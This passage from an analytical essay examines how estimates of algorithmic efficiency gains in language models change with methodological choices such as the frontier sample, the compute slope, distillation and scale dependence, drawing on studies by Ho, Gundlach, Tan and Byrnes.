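|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
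| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| Average slope | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 9× |

With the slope held fixed, switching from the most capable models to those with the highest b multiplies the gain by at most 1.6, and with the Llama 2 slope it makes no difference. Switching from the Llama 2 slope to the Llama 3.1 slope multiplies the gain by 5 on one frontier and by 7.5 on the other. The choice of frontier therefore changes the rate by up to about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and the choice of slope changes it by 0.70 to 0.88.

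A low slope for compute makes progress in methods look faster, as it does in a whole-sample regression. From the Llama 2 row to the Llama 3.1 row, the rise in b increases from 0.26 to 0.40, while the divisor falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. As far as they know, the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled from larger ones. Distillation could have explained the shallow slope. Without the Llama 3.1 family, the capability frontier estimate is 4× or 5× a year, so the family's four models account for most of the upper range.

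The narrow intervals in the last column treat k as known and reflect only how far b scatters around its trend. The intervals for the Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 slopes do not overlap, since the first ends at 10× and the second starts at 20×. A series of records also scatters less than ordinary data because each new record must be higher than the last, which probably helps explain why the highest-b intervals are tighter than the capability-frontier ones.

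### Adding the distilled models

Including distilled models hardly changes the trend in this dataset, although they look more efficient than they are and so might be expected to speed it up. With distilled models included and Qwen 2.5 added as a fourth family, the average slope is 0.1625 and the capability frontier gives about 5× a year instead of 6×. On the highest-b frontier, the Llama 1 figure rises from 8× to 9× and the other two Llama figures stay the same.

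The two groups are hard to separate, though, because developers often do not disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think that even OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. The sample meant to exclude distilled models may therefore contain some.

### What happens with a slope from all models

Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which gave 0.22. With this value, the gain was 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×) on the capability frontier and 3.5× a year (2.6× to 4.8×) among the models with the highest b. The choice of frontier again changes the rate modestly, by a factor of 1.3.

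This slope is almost certainly too high. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so if the regression leaves out dates, the slope also includes gains from better methods. Adding a time term should correct this, and it raises the estimate to about 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×.

The regression, which presumably covers all the models with compute figures, gives a faster rate than either frontier does with the average Llama slope. If weak models were holding the trend back, the regression would be expected to give a slower rate. The difference again comes from the slope. In the regression, b rises by 0.37 a year, so a gain of 20× implies a k of 0.37/ln 20, or about 0.12.

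That is also the Llama 3.1 slope, so the estimates can be compared with k nearly constant. At a k of about 0.12, the regression and the capability frontier both give 20× a year, and the highest-b models give 30×. This is the closest the paper comes to directly comparing all models with record-setters, and the estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.5.

### Estimates that need no slope

In one of two further checks that don't use k, Ho and colleagues applied the record-based method to ten bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. The gains ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

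The bands overlap, so the ten results are not independent. The two highest results, 400× and 300×, come from bands that share two-thirds of their range (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6). Leaving both out lowers the median to 7.5×.

The other check holds compute fixed by tracking the highest capability so far among models within a factor of √2 of a given training compute. The median rise across 19 compute levels was about 0.4 capability units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. Converting that rise into compute saved requires a slope, k. With k at 0.168, the median is equivalent to needing about 11× less compute each year.

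Both medians are close to the 9× estimate from the highest-b models, which makes sense because all three track efficiency records. But results within each check vary so widely that this agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

### Record prices and all prices

*The Price of Progress* offers a cleaner contrast, because Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regression on all their data and on the frontier alone. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark from the number of tokens it used and the lowest prices available between April 2024 and late 2025. Then they regressed the logarithm of that cost on the date and the log-odds of a correct answer. For the frontier version, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

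These rates are based on prices for using models, so they are not comparable with rates for training efficiency, but the difference between the two samples is still informative. The ranges are 90% intervals, and some models count more than once because their price changed.

| Benchmark | All models | Frontier only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all licences | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 1.4 |
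| GPQA Diamond, open-weight models | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 |
| Competition mathematics, all licences | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 1.7 |
| Competition mathematics, open-weight models | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all licences | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | 2.9 |

The frontier rate is higher in all five rows. However, the rows share many models, so they are weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, and the SWE-bench comparison uses only 21 price points, 13 of them on the frontier.

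The paper's best-known result, that better algorithms make models about 3× cheaper to run each year, also depends on this choice. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the rate from record-setting open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep near cost, and removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. This leaves 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3× on competition mathematics. The same adjustment for all open-weight models leaves 1.9× on mathematics and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, where a rate below 1× would mean that algorithms got less efficient.

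Gundlach and colleagues do not conclude that most developers made slower progress. Many were optimising for something else, such as quick responses or abilities that these benchmarks do not test. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the frontier for estimating how cheaply a developer *could* deliver a given score. It also means that the other models' shortfall partly reflects what the benchmark leaves out.

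As in the capability data, another choice, here the score band, can change the rate more than the sample does. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond frontier by score, prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band and 31 a year in the highest.

### A near-perfect fit to 20 models

Curves through frontier models often fit extremely well, which can make them look more trustworthy than curves through everything. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, provide a good example. They tested 80 pretrained models on newly published text and measured the compression rate, the percentage of a text's original size needed to store it using the model's predictions. Lower is better. They fitted the rate to the number of parameters, P, in billions:

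all 80 models: 3.200·P^(−0.290) + 5.328, with an R² of 0.915
20 frontier models: 3.244·P^(−0.304) + 5.016, with an R² of 0.992

A model is on this frontier if no other model of the same size or smaller compresses better. The data are a snapshot and use model size instead of training compute, so they can't give a yearly rate, but they do show how far typical models are from the best. The whole-sample curve puts a 10-billion-parameter model at 6.97%, and the frontier curve reaches that with 5.3 billion parameters, or 1.9× fewer. The reduction is 1.3× for a 1-billion-parameter model and 2.4× for a 30-billion-parameter model.

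R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. From the full group to the frontier models, the unexplained share falls roughly tenfold, from 8.5% to 0.8%. Most of this fall comes from dropping the models that were far from the curve. The typical error falls from 0.293 to 0.125 percentage points, which accounts for a factor of 5.5 once squared. The remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from the frontier models being more spread out than the full group, which makes the same error a smaller share of the total variation.

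They are more spread out partly because the rule always puts the smallest model on the frontier, since there is no smaller model to compare it with. Here that model is SmolLM2-135M, which has the worst overall score of all 80 models.

The rule also forces the points into order, because each larger model on the frontier must compress better than the one before it. Even if size had no effect, chance would put about five of the 80 models on the frontier, and a curve with three adjustable parameters would usually fit their falling series closely. The same applies to a series of records plotted against time.

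A curve that fits well can also be unreliable when extrapolated. For encyclopedia articles, the frontier curve has an R² of 0.960 and levels off at 6.66%, but the curve for all 80 models levels off at 5.76%. The two curves therefore imply that, beyond about 200 billion parameters, the best models would compress worse than average ones. The curves for news and English fiction have the same problem. Tan and colleagues warn that the frontier and its limit may change as they test new models.

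### Gains that grow with scale

Differences in compute may explain part of the gap between frontier and whole-sample rates, separately from weak models or luck. Models on the capability frontier usually use more compute than the rest, and some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Efficiency would then improve faster at the frontier even if every developer followed best practice.

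The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9 in total, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

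They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss fell in proportion to

compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM
compute^(−0.093) for the modern transformer

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The advantage was 7.9× at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29× at a remaining loss of 2.5. A transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the newer versions of those components seem to help about equally at every scale.

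Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives much larger savings. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7× and everything else for 2.6×, about 3,360× in total. The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude.

A 3,360× gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1× a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the researchers put the total gain at perhaps 20×, or only 1.3× a year. If the yearly gain rises evenly between those two scales, the rate would be about 1.3 times as high for models with a thousand times as much compute. That difference is large enough to explain the smaller gaps in this section, but not the 3.8-fold gap in open-weight prices.

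Scale dependence also does not obviously explain why, in the data of Ho and colleagues, the capability frontier gives a *slower* rate than the models with the highest b. It could do so only if the highest-b models were larger still. The rates for different capability bands also show no sign of faster progress at the top, with 5× and 3× a year in the two lowest bands and 2× in the two highest. Prices do fall faster at higher performance levels, but competition and distillation may be part of the reason. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test for scale dependence properly.

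The extrapolation is also long. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

Scale dependence is a further problem for any trend because it makes the rate depend on the baseline. The paper's hypothetical example is a series of transformers that differ only in compute and all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer, which would mean no progress.

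### Is the eight-month halving time an artefact?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds on those experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines a field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing but scale until 2025. He argues that if the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scales as at 2018 scales, the 2024 regression would show an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody improved them after the switch.

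A commenter doubted this because the dataset contains models with different amounts of compute at similar dates, so a regression should be able to detect that later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute.

The commenter is right about data from after the switch, and Byrnes has a point about data that span it. A single fit to both periods has to use one exponent for two designs. Suppose it settles on 0.080, midway between the LSTM's and the transformer's, and compute grows 4.1× a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. After the switch, loss falls faster than that exponent predicts, and the time term absorbs the difference:

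(0.093 − 0.080) / 0.080 × 0.61 = 0.10 orders of magnitude a year

That looks like a gain of 1.26× a year, even with no new methods. Before the switch, the same fit is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. On these numbers, the artefact is well below the 2.8× a year that an eight-month halving time implies.

"Artefact" is also a slightly misleading word for the rest. If the extrapolation holds, someone who trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP in 2023 wasted more than 99.9% of that compute. But two changes account for most of the trend and growing compute budgets account for the rest, so the trend does not reflect a steady stream of inventions.

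Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10× since 2018. He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering that gets more out of the chips, and 8× from better data. Algorithms and data together would then give 40×, or 1.7× a year. He describes this split as only plausible and did not check it in detail.

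Another commenter objected that the experiments covered only a handful of innovations, while DeepSeek and other leading developers have published dozens. One author replied that the paper deliberately stops in mid-2023, like the 2024 regression it tries to explain. Neither result therefore rules out faster progress since then.

The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly published model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes suspects that Gopher had better training data, including far more books. A trend fitted to these three alone would show efficiency falling, while a record series would exclude the two later families.

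Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, gives scale dependence considerable weight but thinks it cannot be the full explanation. He is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. He also finds his own best guess of 10× a year hard to reconcile with how similar model designs have remained. It implies a million-fold saving between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and are not so different. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50× a year, which is wider than almost any gap from the choice of models within one dataset.

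Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers now filter their text heavily and train on material generated by other models. Capabilities also kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which methods that help only at larger scales cannot easily explain.
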